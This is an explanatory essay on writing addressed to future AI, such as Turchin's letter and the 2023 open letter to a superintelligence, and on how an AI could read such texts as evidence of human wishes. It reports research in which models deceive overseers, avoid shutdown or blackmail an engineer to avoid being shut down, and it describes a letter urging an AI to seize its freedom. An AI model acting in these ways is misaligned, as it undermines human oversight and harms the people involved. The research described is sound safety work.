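# Writing aimed at future AI as evidence of what people want

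## What is strategic writing to future AI, and who would read it as evidence?

Strategic writing to future AI is text written at least partly to change what a later AI system believes, values or does. The practice goes back about two decades and has spread since companies began training large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) on much of the public internet. Some people write open letters asking a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to leave humanity alone. Others write more ordinary essays and blog posts than they otherwise would because they expect machines to read them.

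These texts look like statements of what their writers want, so they might also be used as evidence about people. A proposal dating from 2004 describes an AI that would work out what humanity wants on reflection and then act on it. Such an AI would need evidence about people, and human writing is an obvious source. Some of that writing will have come from people who were trying to sway the AI.

### Who writes to future AI, and what for

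Probably the most elaborate letter is Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), which runs to some forty pages. Turchin addresses any AI, but mainly an unfriendly one, since a benevolent AI "may not need to read it". He especially wants to reach what he calls a Young AI, a system that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, so that an argument might still change its course. He offers it around forty independent reasons to spare humanity. Most follow the pattern of Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs a modest gain. For example, the AI may be living inside a simulation that tests how it treats its makers, aliens may be watching, or people may turn out to be useful. In return, he asks the AI to devote only about a millionth of its resources to behaving as a benevolent AI would. Turchin guesses that publishing the letter improves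 humanity's chances of survival by on the order of 1 per cent.

He also lists people who did this before him. In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if a friendly AI were ever built, it would run copies of possible rogue AIs in simulation and switch off any copy that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI would then have to wonder whether it was one of the copies. The same year, J. Storrs Hall opened a book on machine ethics with a letter urging future AIs to keep the consciences people had given them. The artist George Widener makes pictures out of digits as puzzles for a future AI, which might then keep people around for entertainment.

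In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published a similar open letter, which Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) revised. Both versions mostly assume an AI that is indifferent to people and might use their atoms for something else, so they appeal to its self-interest. They argue that the AI may later learn a reason to want humans, and bringing them back would take a lot of resources; that other powerful agents may distrust a partner that seized its makers' property; and that someone may have hidden code in the AI that punishes an attack. Chakrabarti extends the plea from humanity to the living systems of the Earth and tries to remove reasons that only a human would find moving. The text is meant to enter training data and keep improving through comments from people and perhaps from AIs. Chakrabarti concedes that this is likely "quixotic", and that an advanced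 AI will probably already know the arguments and be able to refute them.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with a large following among people who work on AI, argues in *You Should Write More Online* against the growing habit of keeping one's text away from AI companies. In Gwern's view, people who don't write leave their values, preferences and goals out of future models. One benefit of writing is immediate, since models trained on a lot of Gwern's text become more useful to Gwern. The larger benefit is speculative. As AI systems come to learn from text and simulated worlds they create themselves, their initial training data may shape everything that follows.

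Gwern went further in an interview, comparing writing to a vote on what AI becomes and silence to abdication. Dan Kagan-Kans quotes the remark in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an October 2025 article in The American Scholar. There is also a personal hope that a later AI might reconstruct individual people from the traces they left. In that case, Gwern suggests, one can "write for the persona you'd like to become", though the resulting record will show the writer with fewer flaws than they had.

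The economist Tyler Cowen gives tamer reasons in *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*, a 2025 column for Bloomberg. He wants to teach the models and correct their views, which multiplies a writer's influence now that people ask chatbots their questions. He thinks being nice to AIs may help a writer, since they might return the courtesy by treating the writer as important, though he admits this is conjecture. He also expects AIs to remember writers whom people forget, so he advises giving them a sense of "what upsets you, what you really treasure".

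Only some writing aimed at future AI is about what its author wants. Cowen's explanations of economics reveal little about his wishes, except that he wants models to know economics. His account of what he treasures and Turchin's plea for human survival bear directly on their authors' wishes, and both authors hope to persuade their readers.

### Two ways a text can matter

A text can affect a later AI through training. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time. A letter included in that text also changes the numbers, and nobody checks whether its author meant it.

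The other route is inference, meaning drawing a conclusion from evidence (engineers also use the word for running a trained model). Here a reader treats the text as a clue and asks what sort of person, with what wishes, would have written it. The same text can have very different effects through the two routes. A thousand copies of a letter influence a model more in training than one copy does, but a reader drawing conclusions about the author learns almost nothing from the extra copies. An insincere letter can also influence training just as much as a sincere one.

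Several groups have tested the training route. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of invented scenarios with two options, one well-behaved and one misaligned, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs, roughly 1% of the total, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and still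 9% for the model given extra documents about well-behaved AIs.

The effect shrank in a more realistic setting. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained a model the size of the company's o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then gave it reasoning training. On questions close to the documents, texts about loyal AI and texts about treacherous AI still shifted its answers in opposite directions, though less than before. In realistic chats, and in tasks where the model acted on its own, the difference mostly disappeared.

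Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and gains of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). Kutasov and colleagues suspect that earlier models had learned from science fiction how a cornered AI behaves, and acted that way in situations their safety training didn't cover.

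Later training can sometimes undo such effects very easily. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on 3,000 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of animal ethics, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but the lead was gone after 5,000 samples of unrelated training. In the newest experiment, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world of trading ships in which a model chooses crews either by an egalitarian charter or for profit. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, a large model followed it in 90% of cases where it conflicted with profit. Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the 8,192 later training examples (2%) to favour profit, and the rate fell to 13%. Oddly, the model still discussed and endorsed the charter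 in conversation about as often as before.

Text about AI can change a model's behavior, especially when nothing later in training contradicts it, and a small amount of targeted training can outweigh a large amount of such text. But none of these experiments tested a letter. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens, while Turchin's forty pages come to perhaps 25,000, so he would need something like 200,000 copies in the training data to match that amount. Text also doesn't reliably have the effect its author intends. In the same experiment, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one after both had gone through assistant training.

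Aaron Silverbook has tried to supply this kind of writing in bulk. His *Silicon Morality Plays* introduced five thousand AI-generated novels that retell classic plots with a helpful AI companion added. A follow-up, *Special Persona Training*, describes forty thousand stories about angelic beings who never fail humanity, with a prompt telling the model that it is one of them. The results were mildly positive, but simply repeating the message seemed to work better than the stories.

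In *Writing For The AIs*, a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that one essay will have little effect on what an AI believes. His example is a good argument for atheism. Because religion is a touchy subject, developers will train the model to be neutral, and this will outweigh whatever it learned from the internet. The 2% result suggests he is right that training for neutrality is the stronger influence. If developers don't intervene, an AI that averages over its training data will give little weight to one essay among millennia of writing on religion, while an AI that thinks the question through for itself will soon get beyond anything the essay could add. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher quoted in The American Scholar, similarly expects "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence" if AIs outgrow their training data. Kagan-Kans thinks there may be a reason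 to write anyway, just as people vote without expecting to decide the election because expressing their wishes matters to them.

Alexander's dilemma is a much stronger objection to writing arguments for future AI than to writing that serves as evidence of what people want. A superintelligence can reconstruct the case for atheism without a blogger's help, but it cannot work out from first principles whether a particular person wanted to be revived after death, or how much they cared about what happened to pigs. It needs information about that person, and their writing provides some even if its arguments are bad.

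### An AI that asks what people want

The best-known proposal for an AI that would need such information is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts by distinguishing what someone decides from what Yudkowsky calls their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, since he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would not really help him.

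Most wishes take more extrapolation than this. Fred may be wrong about many facts, may never have thought about the question, or may have desires he would rather not have. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating much further, and doing it for everybody. In his one-sentence version, humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It includes the extrapolated wishes that converge and support one another, and the extrapolation and interpretation should be done as people would want. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could then revise or replace.

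People's volition can't be observed directly, so the AI in Yudkowsky's procedure has to construct it from knowledge about them. He suggests that this knowledge might include a complete readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. The AI combines it with what it knows about the world (such as which box holds the diamond), does what he calls "something complicated", and arrives at an account of what the person would want. It extrapolates minds and at no stage carries out a sentence that somebody wrote.

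A text can therefore enter Yudkowsky's procedure only at the beginning, as evidence about its author's mind. Suppose a diamond is in box B, and Fred leaves a note that reads "box A, please". An AI that obeys the note gives him an empty box. An AI that uses the note as evidence concludes that Fred wants the diamond and believes it is in A, so it gives him B. A text can thus be wrong about nearly everything and still be informative about its author. Gwern's image of writing as voting also fits training better than it fits this procedure, because every extra page used in training has some influence on the model, while Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to work out what people wish for, not to add up what they wrote.

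How much would text matter, if the AI could simply read brains? For people it could scan, perhaps very little. Text matters when the AI has to make do with the approximate model: early on, before it has better instruments, or for people who refuse a scan, or for the dead. The dead are a doubtful case for CEV itself, because Yudkowsky speaks of taking into account the wishes of the billions now alive. Alexander, though, imagines an AI that leaves important questions to an electorate of all humans, living and dead, by polling simulations of them. For most of the dead who left any record, writing would be a large part of what the simulation had to go on. (He also wonders whether a whole writing career is really the best way to cast such a vote, when a short list of moral opinions might do.)

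In this report, "the reader" means a hypothetical AI that uses human writing as evidence of what people want, whether or not it follows Yudkowsky's recipe in detail.

### Considered writing and strategic writing

When people contrast a letter to a superintelligence with, say, a text message to a friend, they are usually contrasting two things at once. The letter's writer has thought about what they want and is also trying to get something from an AI. A piece of writing can have either property without the other.

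A text is considered if its author has weighed what they want. Turchin's message is both considered and strategic. A moral treatise is considered, as is a diary in which someone spends a winter deciding whether to have children, but neither is strategic unless the writer had machines in mind. People produce unreflective writing, such as a shopping list or a complaint about a late train, in passing, without weighing what they want or thinking of an AI reader. Strategic texts can also be hasty, as when someone ends a post with "be nice to me, future AI" to influence a later system without having considered very much.

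Any comparison needs to separate the writer's motive from the care taken in writing. If the reader trusts text messages more than letters to an AI, the reason might be that the letter-writers had a motive to shape what they wrote, or that deliberate writing of any kind leaves out things people reveal in passing. If it trusts the letters more, the reason could be the thought behind them, which treatises and diaries offer without the motive. The effect of the motive alone can be tested by comparing a letter to an AI with an equally careful text that was not meant for one.

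The boundary of strategic writing is unclear. An AI may process text that wasn't written for it. Cowen points out that anyone who has posted on social media already has AIs in the audience, but most of those people were talking to their friends. Writers can also intend to reach an AI to varying degrees, and the text often doesn't show it. Turchin names his audience on the first page, whereas someone who follows Gwern's advice might publish an honest account of a favourite walk partly in the hope that a future model will know about such walks. People who aren't thinking of AI may also write to persuade. Philosophers want to win arguments with other philosophers, and many diarists write partly for posterity.

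### Does the aim spoil the evidence?

A text is evidence of a wish to the extent that people who have the wish are more likely to write it than people who don't. Strategic writing can narrow that gap. Suppose Fred learns that the person handing out diamonds gives the bigger one to whoever seems to want it most. He will then write that he badly needs a diamond whether or not he does, so the reader can no longer tell from his note how much he cares. The note is still some evidence of what he wants, because he took the trouble to write it and asked for a diamond when he could have asked for a banana.

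Chakrabarti seems to have noticed that the letters could serve as evidence of what people want. One passage presents the letter itself as some evidence that its writers would place real value on the chance to argue first if they expected an AI to kill them. This claim rests on the fact that they wrote, so it could hold even if every argument about aliens and simulations failed.

The reader could take such a text at face value, or give it less weight because its author wrote it to influence the reader. Ignoring the text entirely would discard the testimony of people who cared enough to address the reader directly, but always taking such texts at face value would reward whoever exaggerates most. The right weight depends on whether the intent to influence makes the text worthless as evidence or only less reliable, and, if less reliable, by how much.

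## What does a text written to persuade reveal about its author?

People who write to a future AI do so voluntarily, choosing it over other uses of their time. When they write to persuade, they pick words for the effect they expect, and they prefer that effect to what would otherwise happen. A reader who works out what effect an author intended therefore learns something about what the author wants, even if the reader believes none of the text's claims.

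A sales pitch for a credit card is excellent evidence that the salesperson wants people to sign up, even though it is poor evidence that the card is good.

Each step of this argument can fail. People sometimes sign texts that somebody else wrote, write to impress their friends without caring what an AI does, or ask for things they want only because they are mistaken about something. A reader can look for each of these problems. An author's hope of influencing the reader isn't one of them, because that hope is what makes the text evidence of what the author wants.

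### Solving for the author

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) model this kind of reasoning formally. In their model, a listener uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, to infer the state of the world from a speaker's words. For each possible state, the listener multiplies how likely the state seemed beforehand by how likely a speaker would be to choose those words if that state were true.

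In the simplest models the speaker only wants to inform. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) adds mixed motives. Its speaker cares about a blend of two rewards, the listener's ($R_L$) and their own ($R_S$):

$R_{joint} = \lambda R_L + (1 - \lambda) R_S$

Here λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker favours words that lead the listener to actions with a high joint reward. The listener, who has some idea of λ and $R_S$, uses those words to infer $R_L$ and so judge whether the advice is good for them.

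People seem to reason roughly like this. In one experiment, 626 Americans judged recommendations, such as a tip about a credit card. The tip came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner, who would earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a sign-up. The larger the bonus, the less people believed that the card was good, because the bonus could explain the recommendation by itself. The effect was weaker when the adviser cared about them. In all three scenarios, average answers across the sixteen combinations of adviser and bonus correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher.

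An AI that wants to know what an author wishes for has a different unknown. The card buyer knows roughly what the adviser stands to gain and wants to find out about the card. The AI may already know everything about the card, so to speak, and wants to find out what the adviser stands to gain. Let t be the text, W the author's wishes, B their beliefs about the reader, and C what writing costs them. Then:

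$P(W \mid t) \propto \sum_{B,C} P(t \mid W, B, C)\, P(W, B, C)$

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with those wishes, beliefs and costs would write this text. The second is how common that combination is among people. The reader sums over B and C because it usually can't observe them.

Whether someone writes a persuasive text can depend as much on how likely they think it is to work, and how much effort it takes, as on what they want. Turchin thinks that publishing his letter improves humanity's chances by about 1%, and anyone who believed that would need only a moderate concern for humanity to write forty pages. Chakrabarti suspects that his own letter is quixotic but wrote it anyway, so either he cares a great deal or he had another reason to write, such as the discussion he says he hopes to prompt. A long letter shows roughly that the author's concern, multiplied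 by their estimate of success, outweighed the effort of writing it, but not whether the concern or the estimate was large.

### What the 2023 letter asks for

In 2023, four authors published an open letter to a superintelligence, and Chakrabarti later revised it. The letter contains requests, arguments and some self-description, and these deserve very different weights as evidence.

The main request is that the AI spare humanity, but the letter also includes fallbacks. If the AI is determined to kill people, the authors ask it to at least make sure that it can bring them back, and to talk with them at length beforehand. They also ask it to consider giving people a few more centuries to find ways of being useful, in conditions no worse than those of 2023. These fallbacks show that the authors would rather humanity survived than died and came back, and would rather it came back than stayed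 dead.

The arguments reveal less about what the authors want, because the authors picked them to move an indifferent AI. They appeal to the possible uses of humans and to property rights, and they suggest that the AI might be in a simulation and that aliens might be watching. Presumably the chance that aliens are watching is not why anyone wants their friends to go on living. Turchin is open about choosing ideas for their effect on an AI. He lists ideas from philosophy and AI research that he would rather a young AI didn't take literally, including the idea that God certainly doesn't exist. He objects to that idea, whether or not it is true, because an AI that believed it would expect no punishment.

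An AI that mistook the arguments for the authors' values could make a serious mistake. One commenter on the letter worried that the arguments might persuade an AI to keep humans alive without giving them lives worth living. The arguments alone do seem to allow this, since keeping a few thousand people in storage would preserve most of the option value. But the request for conditions at least as good as today's rules out that outcome.

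Still, arguments are some evidence of what their writers value, because people are bad at arguing from values they don't hold. Feinberg and Willer (2015) concluded in *From Gulf to Bridge* that political advocates' own moral convictions make it harder for them to argue in their opponents' terms. When conservatives had a cash incentive to write persuasively to liberals in favor of making English the official language of the United States, 59% drew on conservative values and only 8% on liberal ones. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that people asked for a moral argument tend to give the one they believe in.

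The letters also hint at what their authors value. The 2023 version credits free markets with the AI's existence and calls property rights their cornerstone, so its authors probably think well of markets. Chakrabarti keeps the argument but describes markets as "extremely imperfect". He also suggests that an AI might show the Earth off to visiting aliens as an "exquisite ornament". This appeals to the AI's interests, but it reads as though he loves human culture and wanted a reason to mention it.

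A weak argument may count against the claim it supports, because readers may assume that the writer had nothing stronger. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game. A contestant sees five sticks, each one to nine inches long, and earns a reward if a judge decides that their average length is above five inches. The contestant may show the judge only one stick. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", but a judge may reason that the contestant would have shown a longer stick if there had been one. Of 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their most persuasive stick. Among them, weak evidence backfired, with an average rating of 34.7 where 50 was neutral. Participants who didn't expect this gave an average rating of 50.1.

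The 2023 letter closes by asking the AI to think of better reasons for sparing humanity than its authors could. An AI that expects persuaders to present their strongest argument should conclude that the authors had no better one for an indifferent machine. They may still have had stronger reasons of their own for wanting humanity to live, since they would have left out any that wouldn't persuade such a reader.

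Self-description is probably the least reliable of the three. The authors promise to be kind to any superintelligence that respects humanity, should they ever have power over one, and say that most people would happily go on producing training data. Whether or not this is true, they would have good reason to say it to something that might kill them, and making the promise requires no sacrifice. Their statements mainly show what they think an AI would like to hear. Chakrabarti's version admits that people have often treated weaker creatures badly and are confused about their own values. This sounds more candid, but an author can also use candour to win trust.

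### A letter that cites itself as evidence

One short passage in the 2023 letter addresses an AI that already considers itself aligned with human values. The letter asks this AI to check whether it has dropped a minus sign somewhere, then tells it that humans strongly value their survival. The passage hardly bargains, because an imagined reader that cares what people want only needs to be told what that is.

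This passage is the source of the claim that the letter is evidence of what its authors would value, and Chakrabarti's revision repeats the claim in slightly different words. Both versions add that the authors would greatly value the chance to argue, even if their arguments turned out to be futile.

The letter supports only part of this. The 2023 version says that its authors hope to convince the AI, so the letter shows that they value being able to argue when it might work. It would show that they value arguing even when it is futile only if they had expected to fail. Chakrabarti comes closer, since he thinks the AI can probably refute him. But he too was writing in safety and for publication, and someone who enjoys writing an essay may not want to spend their last hour on one.

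A commenter on the 2023 letter thought that a heartfelt appeal from every human who doesn't want to die would be much more convincing, and added one: "I don't want to die, AI." This won't sway an AI that doesn't care. But an AI trying to find out what the commenter wants can learn about as much on the central point from those six words as from the whole letter, without having to discount any of them as tactics. The words reveal less about how strongly the commenter feels, because they took a few seconds to type, and they reveal very little that was new.

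### Common wishes and contested ones

How much a reader learns from a text depends partly on how common they thought the wish was beforehand. Suppose people who hold a wish are 40 times as likely to make a particular request as people who don't, but only 1.5 times as likely to make a particular argument. These numbers and the starting probabilities in the table are invented. The reader converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies by 40 or 1.5, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, a starting probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 40 for the request gives odds of 40 to 9, or about 82%.

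| The author's wish | Before reading | After the request (×40) | After the argument (×1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be killed by an AI | 99% | 99.97% | 99.3% |
| That AI should eventually take over from humanity | 10% | 82% | 14% |

The plea for survival is strong evidence for something the reader already knew. An equally strong request for something contested turns a fairly unlikely guess about what the writer wants into a likely one. So the most useful parts of a letter to a future AI are those where the writer asks for something that many other people would not.

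In his revision of the 2023 letter, Chakrabarti pleads for ecosystems and says that he seeks only a deferral, perhaps for hundreds of years, so that the larger project of intelligence can continue. The passages he copied word for word are weaker evidence about him than those he altered, because leaving a sentence alone takes no effort. The 2023 letter dismisses people who favour human extinction as probably suffering from psychological problems. Chakrabarti instead says that the view is controversial and has complex roots. He had no need to make this change unless he disagreed with the original or expected the new wording to help.

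Requests can also be tactical. Someone who wants humanity to last forever might ask a much stronger party for only a few centuries because they don't expect to get more. Turchin asks for about a millionth of the AI's resources, and presumably he wouldn't mind if humanity got more. The direction of a request is usually good evidence of what its author wants, but the amount is better read as a minimum. If the request for a deferral were only three times as likely to come from someone who wants AI to take over eventually as from someone who doesn't, the 10% in the table would rise to 25% instead of 82%.

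### Authors who want something else

An author who lies to an AI about which outcome they want risks getting one they don't want if the AI believes them. Someone who tells this lie must therefore expect the AI to ignore the request or do the opposite, or must be after something other than the outcome. Authors can lie about how badly they want something, or how deserving they are, without this risk.

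The second experiment in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* suggests that people grasp this distinction. The researchers told 555 people about bonuses that the adviser and the listener would share, or about other arrangements that rewarded both. In these cases, a larger incentive made people trust the advice more. A rule of discounting advice from anyone with something to gain had fitted the first experiment's answers well, but here it often predicted the opposite effect. Someone writing to an AI that means to satisfy their wishes is in a similar position, because they gain if it understands those wishes correctly. Their interests diverge when the AI has to weigh one person's wishes against another's and the writer might gain by exaggerating, a problem that economists have studied formally.

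Writing for status weakens the evidence more than writing to persuade does. In the table's second example, suppose (again with invented numbers) that the request is written by 40 in every 10,000 people who hold the wish and 1 in every 10,000 who don't, which gives the ratio of 40. If letters to AI then become fashionable, and another 10 in every 10,000 from each group write the same request to be admired, the ratio drops to 50 to 11, or about 4.5. The reader's estimate of the probability that the writer holds the wish is then 34% instead of 82%. This happens even if the new writers aren't trying to deceive anyone, because their reason for writing has nothing to do with the wish.

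A human audience may do less harm to a text's value as evidence. The 2023 authors say they argue at greater length than the AI would need because they hope to attract people who can improve the arguments. One commenter wrote that the letter had eased their severe anxiety about AI, and another thought people should be pleading with AI's developers instead. An author who wanted to recruit helpers, warn the public or comfort the frightened would most likely still want humanity to survive, so the request remains good evidence. But the arguments are harder to interpret because the reader can't tell which audience each one was for.

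A request can be very different from the wish behind it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, got 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with "almost every line" of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Yet everyone who responded thought that AI was moving too fast. They had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

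The sample is small, and people willing to discuss their signature may not be typical. But an AI that took those signatures at face value would conclude that all the signatories wanted a six-month pause, when several didn't. If it asked what they were trying to achieve, it would probably reach the vaguer but more accurate conclusion that they wanted AI development to slow down and people to take the risks seriously. Signatories also don't choose the words, only whether to add their name, so a signature shows little more than that they thought the letter did more good than harm. The wording of the request reveals more about the people who drafted it.

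Hired authors are an extreme case. When a client pays for a letter, the client chooses its purpose, so the letter is evidence of the client's wishes. It is little evidence about the writer, beyond the fact that they took the job. People often read too much about the writer into such a text, an error psychologists call correspondence bias. According to *Inflated Applicants*, judging what a person is like requires subtracting the effect of their situation from their behaviour, and people subtract too little.

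Psychologists often study the bias with assigned essays. In *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire*, for instance, 89 students read an essay for or against affirmative action by a student called Pat, and then judged Pat's real opinion. Some had been told that Pat chose which side to argue, and others that a professor had assigned it. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* used speeches in favour of legalising medical marijuana. Participants rated the speaker's real opinion from 1 (opposes it) to 7 (supports it). They gave a human speaker who had chosen the topic 5.72, and one who had been made to give the speech only slightly less, 5.31. This may not all be bias, because about 92% of the people surveyed favoured legalisation, so a speaker under orders probably did too. The result depended mostly on how likely the speaker was to hold that view before giving the speech,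 as it does with pleas for survival.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models versions of such tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, estimated quantities in a picture and then saw another player's answer. They revised their estimates further towards that answer when they had secretly observed it than when the other player had offered it as advice. In the credit card scenario and two similar ones, the judgments of models without special training in reasoning correlated with people's at above 0.9. Reasoning models, surprisingly, did somewhat worse. On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the models' judgments barely tracked the rational model, with correlations below 0.2. Reminding the models to think about the speaker's intentions and incentives helped considerably.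 A real letter to an AI, with its footnotes, jokes and digressions, is much more like these sponsorship messages than like the simple scenarios.

Some evidence also suggests that models judge motives too charitably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that, when asked about a whistleblower's motives, models rated duty and concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower. Measurements of the models' internal states suggest that this happened because the signal for bad motives was weak and because the ratings for good motives were higher than the internal signal warranted. If the same holds for letters, such models would miss some of the people who write for status or money. Later models may well be better at this, and nothing suggests that the problem is hard in principle.

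### Opposite requests and mistaken ones

In one reply to the 2023 letter, also written to future AI, the author rejects most of the letter's arguments and advises a future AI to win its freedom, keep a few thousand humans in a space habitat and sterilise the Earth. At face value, this is a request for the near-extinction of humanity. But the author also hopes for mercy, dwells on how cruelly people treat animals, and says that humanity might avoid the conflict by not trying to enslave AI. A commenter thought the piece might convince more people they were in danger.

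The author may have been trying to shame or frighten human readers, or to win favour with whoever ends up in power. They may even want what they ask for, but few people do, and the other motives are common. If 1% of people held such a wish, and they were 4.5 times as likely as everyone else to write the letter, the probability that its author held the wish would still be only about 4%. The 2023 authors' remark about psychological problems is an attempt to reduce the weight given to the wishes of people who favour extinction. It isn't a good reason to disregard those people, and it is better evidence about the authors who made it than about them. Turchin does something similar when he tells the AI to use only the version of his letter that he has authorised.

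Mistaken beliefs cause a different problem, because they can lead someone to sincerely ask for something they don't want. Yudkowsky's Fred does this when he asks for box A, although the diamond he wants is in box B. The 2023 letter assumes an AI that might take people apart for their atoms. If nobody ever builds such an AI, the plea is unnecessary, but the wish to live remains. In other cases, the wish itself depends on the belief. Two people might each ask an AI never to scan their brain, one because they think the scan would kill them and the other because they don't want anyone looking. If scanning turns out to be harmless, only the second person still has a reason to object.

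An AI can't tell these two people apart from the request alone, but it can from their reasons, provided they gave their own and not ones picked to impress a machine. For wishes of this kind, a sincere explanation may be more useful to the AI than the request, and an author who replaces that explanation with a cleverer argument removes the part the AI most needs.

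## Can wishes be recovered from reports shaped to get a result?

To infer someone's wishes from a persuasive text, a reader needs some idea of what the author expected it to achieve. Economists face the same problem when people fill in a form that decides what they get. If some answers get better results than others, people stop answering honestly, but a researcher who knows how the form works can sometimes still work out what they wanted.

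### Choosing a school in Cambridge

Families in Cambridge, Massachusetts, apply for public kindergarten places by ranking up to three programmes. In the first round, each school considers only the children whose families ranked it first. Children with a sibling at the school have priority, followed by those for whom it is one of the two nearest schools, and a lottery settles ties. Children who don't get in compete in the second round for any seats left at their second choice, and those still without a place do the same for their third.

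This makes honest ranking risky. In a typical year, about 60 families ranked the most popular school, Graham & Parks, first, and it had 41 seats. Nearly every school also splits its seats between children who qualify for free or reduced-price lunches and children who pay full price, and the full-price group faces much more competition. A full-price child had roughly a 22% chance of getting into Graham & Parks if the family ranked it first and practically none if they ranked it second. At Haggerty, another popular school, the chances were 45% and 5%. A family that ranks Graham & Parks first and doesn't get in will probably find Haggerty full too, so some families who like Graham & Parks best do better to rank Haggerty first.

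Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, studied about 2,100 of these applications, made over five years. They first checked whether families respond to the rules. A family living just inside the zone where a school gives priority to neighbours should like that school about as much as a family just outside it. Yet the share of families ranking a school first dropped by 5.75 percentage points at the edge of the zone. The drop was 7.3 points at schools popular enough to turn children away, and 2.1 points at the others, which could have been chance. When they repeated the test at an imaginary boundary that didn't affect priority, the drop disappeared.

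### Working back from a ranking

Every ranking a family could submit gives the child some chance at each school. Agarwal and Somaini therefore treat submitting a ranking as choosing one lottery over all the others on offer. Let v be a list of how much the family values each school, and let $L_R$ be the chances that come with ranking R. If the family picks the best lottery, then for every other ranking R′:

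$v \cdot L_R \ge v \cdot L_{R'}$

Each ranking is thus compatible with some sets of values and rules out the rest.

In an invented example, school A admits one in five of the children who rank it first. School B admits everyone who ranks it first and then has no room left. School C always has room, but families give it a value of zero. Ranking A first is therefore worth a fifth of A's value, while ranking B first is worth all of B's. A family that ranks A first shows that it values A at least five times as much as B. A family that ranks B first may well prefer A, but values it at most five times as much as B. A researcher would learn from an honest ranking which school each family preferred, but not how strongly, so a strategic ranking can be more informative about strength of preference.

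A single ranking still leaves much about a family's preferences unknown. To estimate how preferences vary across the city, Agarwal and Somaini used the distance from each home to each school. They assumed that an extra mile makes a school less attractive, and that families hadn't chosen their homes because of an unobserved preference for a particular school. They could then compare otherwise similar families living at different distances to estimate, in miles, how much everything else about a school mattered to them. This method estimates how common different preferences are, but doesn't establish what any particular family wanted.

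On this reading, 83% of children got the school their family ranked first, but only 72% got their family's true favourite. For paid-lunch children the figures were 79% and 65%. Graham & Parks was the true favourite of about a quarter of all families, though only 14% ranked it first. Taken at face value, the rankings suggest that paid-lunch families would travel 1.3 miles further to attend Graham & Parks than an average school, but the estimate rises to 1.9 miles after allowing for strategy. Districts have used rankings like these to judge which schools need improving, and a district that took them at face value would underrate the schools families most wanted.

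The strategising also did some good. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that the average child did slightly better under the Cambridge rule, by the equivalent of 0.08 miles, than they would have under deferred acceptance, where families can't gain by misreporting. This is partly because the families who took a risk on a popular school tended to be those who wanted it most. But if Agarwal and Somaini assume that every ranking was honest, they find that deferred acceptance does better.

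### What the researchers had to know

Agarwal and Somaini knew exactly how the district turned rankings into places, so they could estimate a child's chances under any ranking by rerunning the admissions process many times on samples of the real applications. But the method depends on what families believed about their chances, and those beliefs may have been wrong. Agarwal and Somaini therefore tried several assumptions: that families knew the true chances, that they went by the previous year's, or that they knew roughly how popular each school was but not how priority and lunch status affected their own child's chances.

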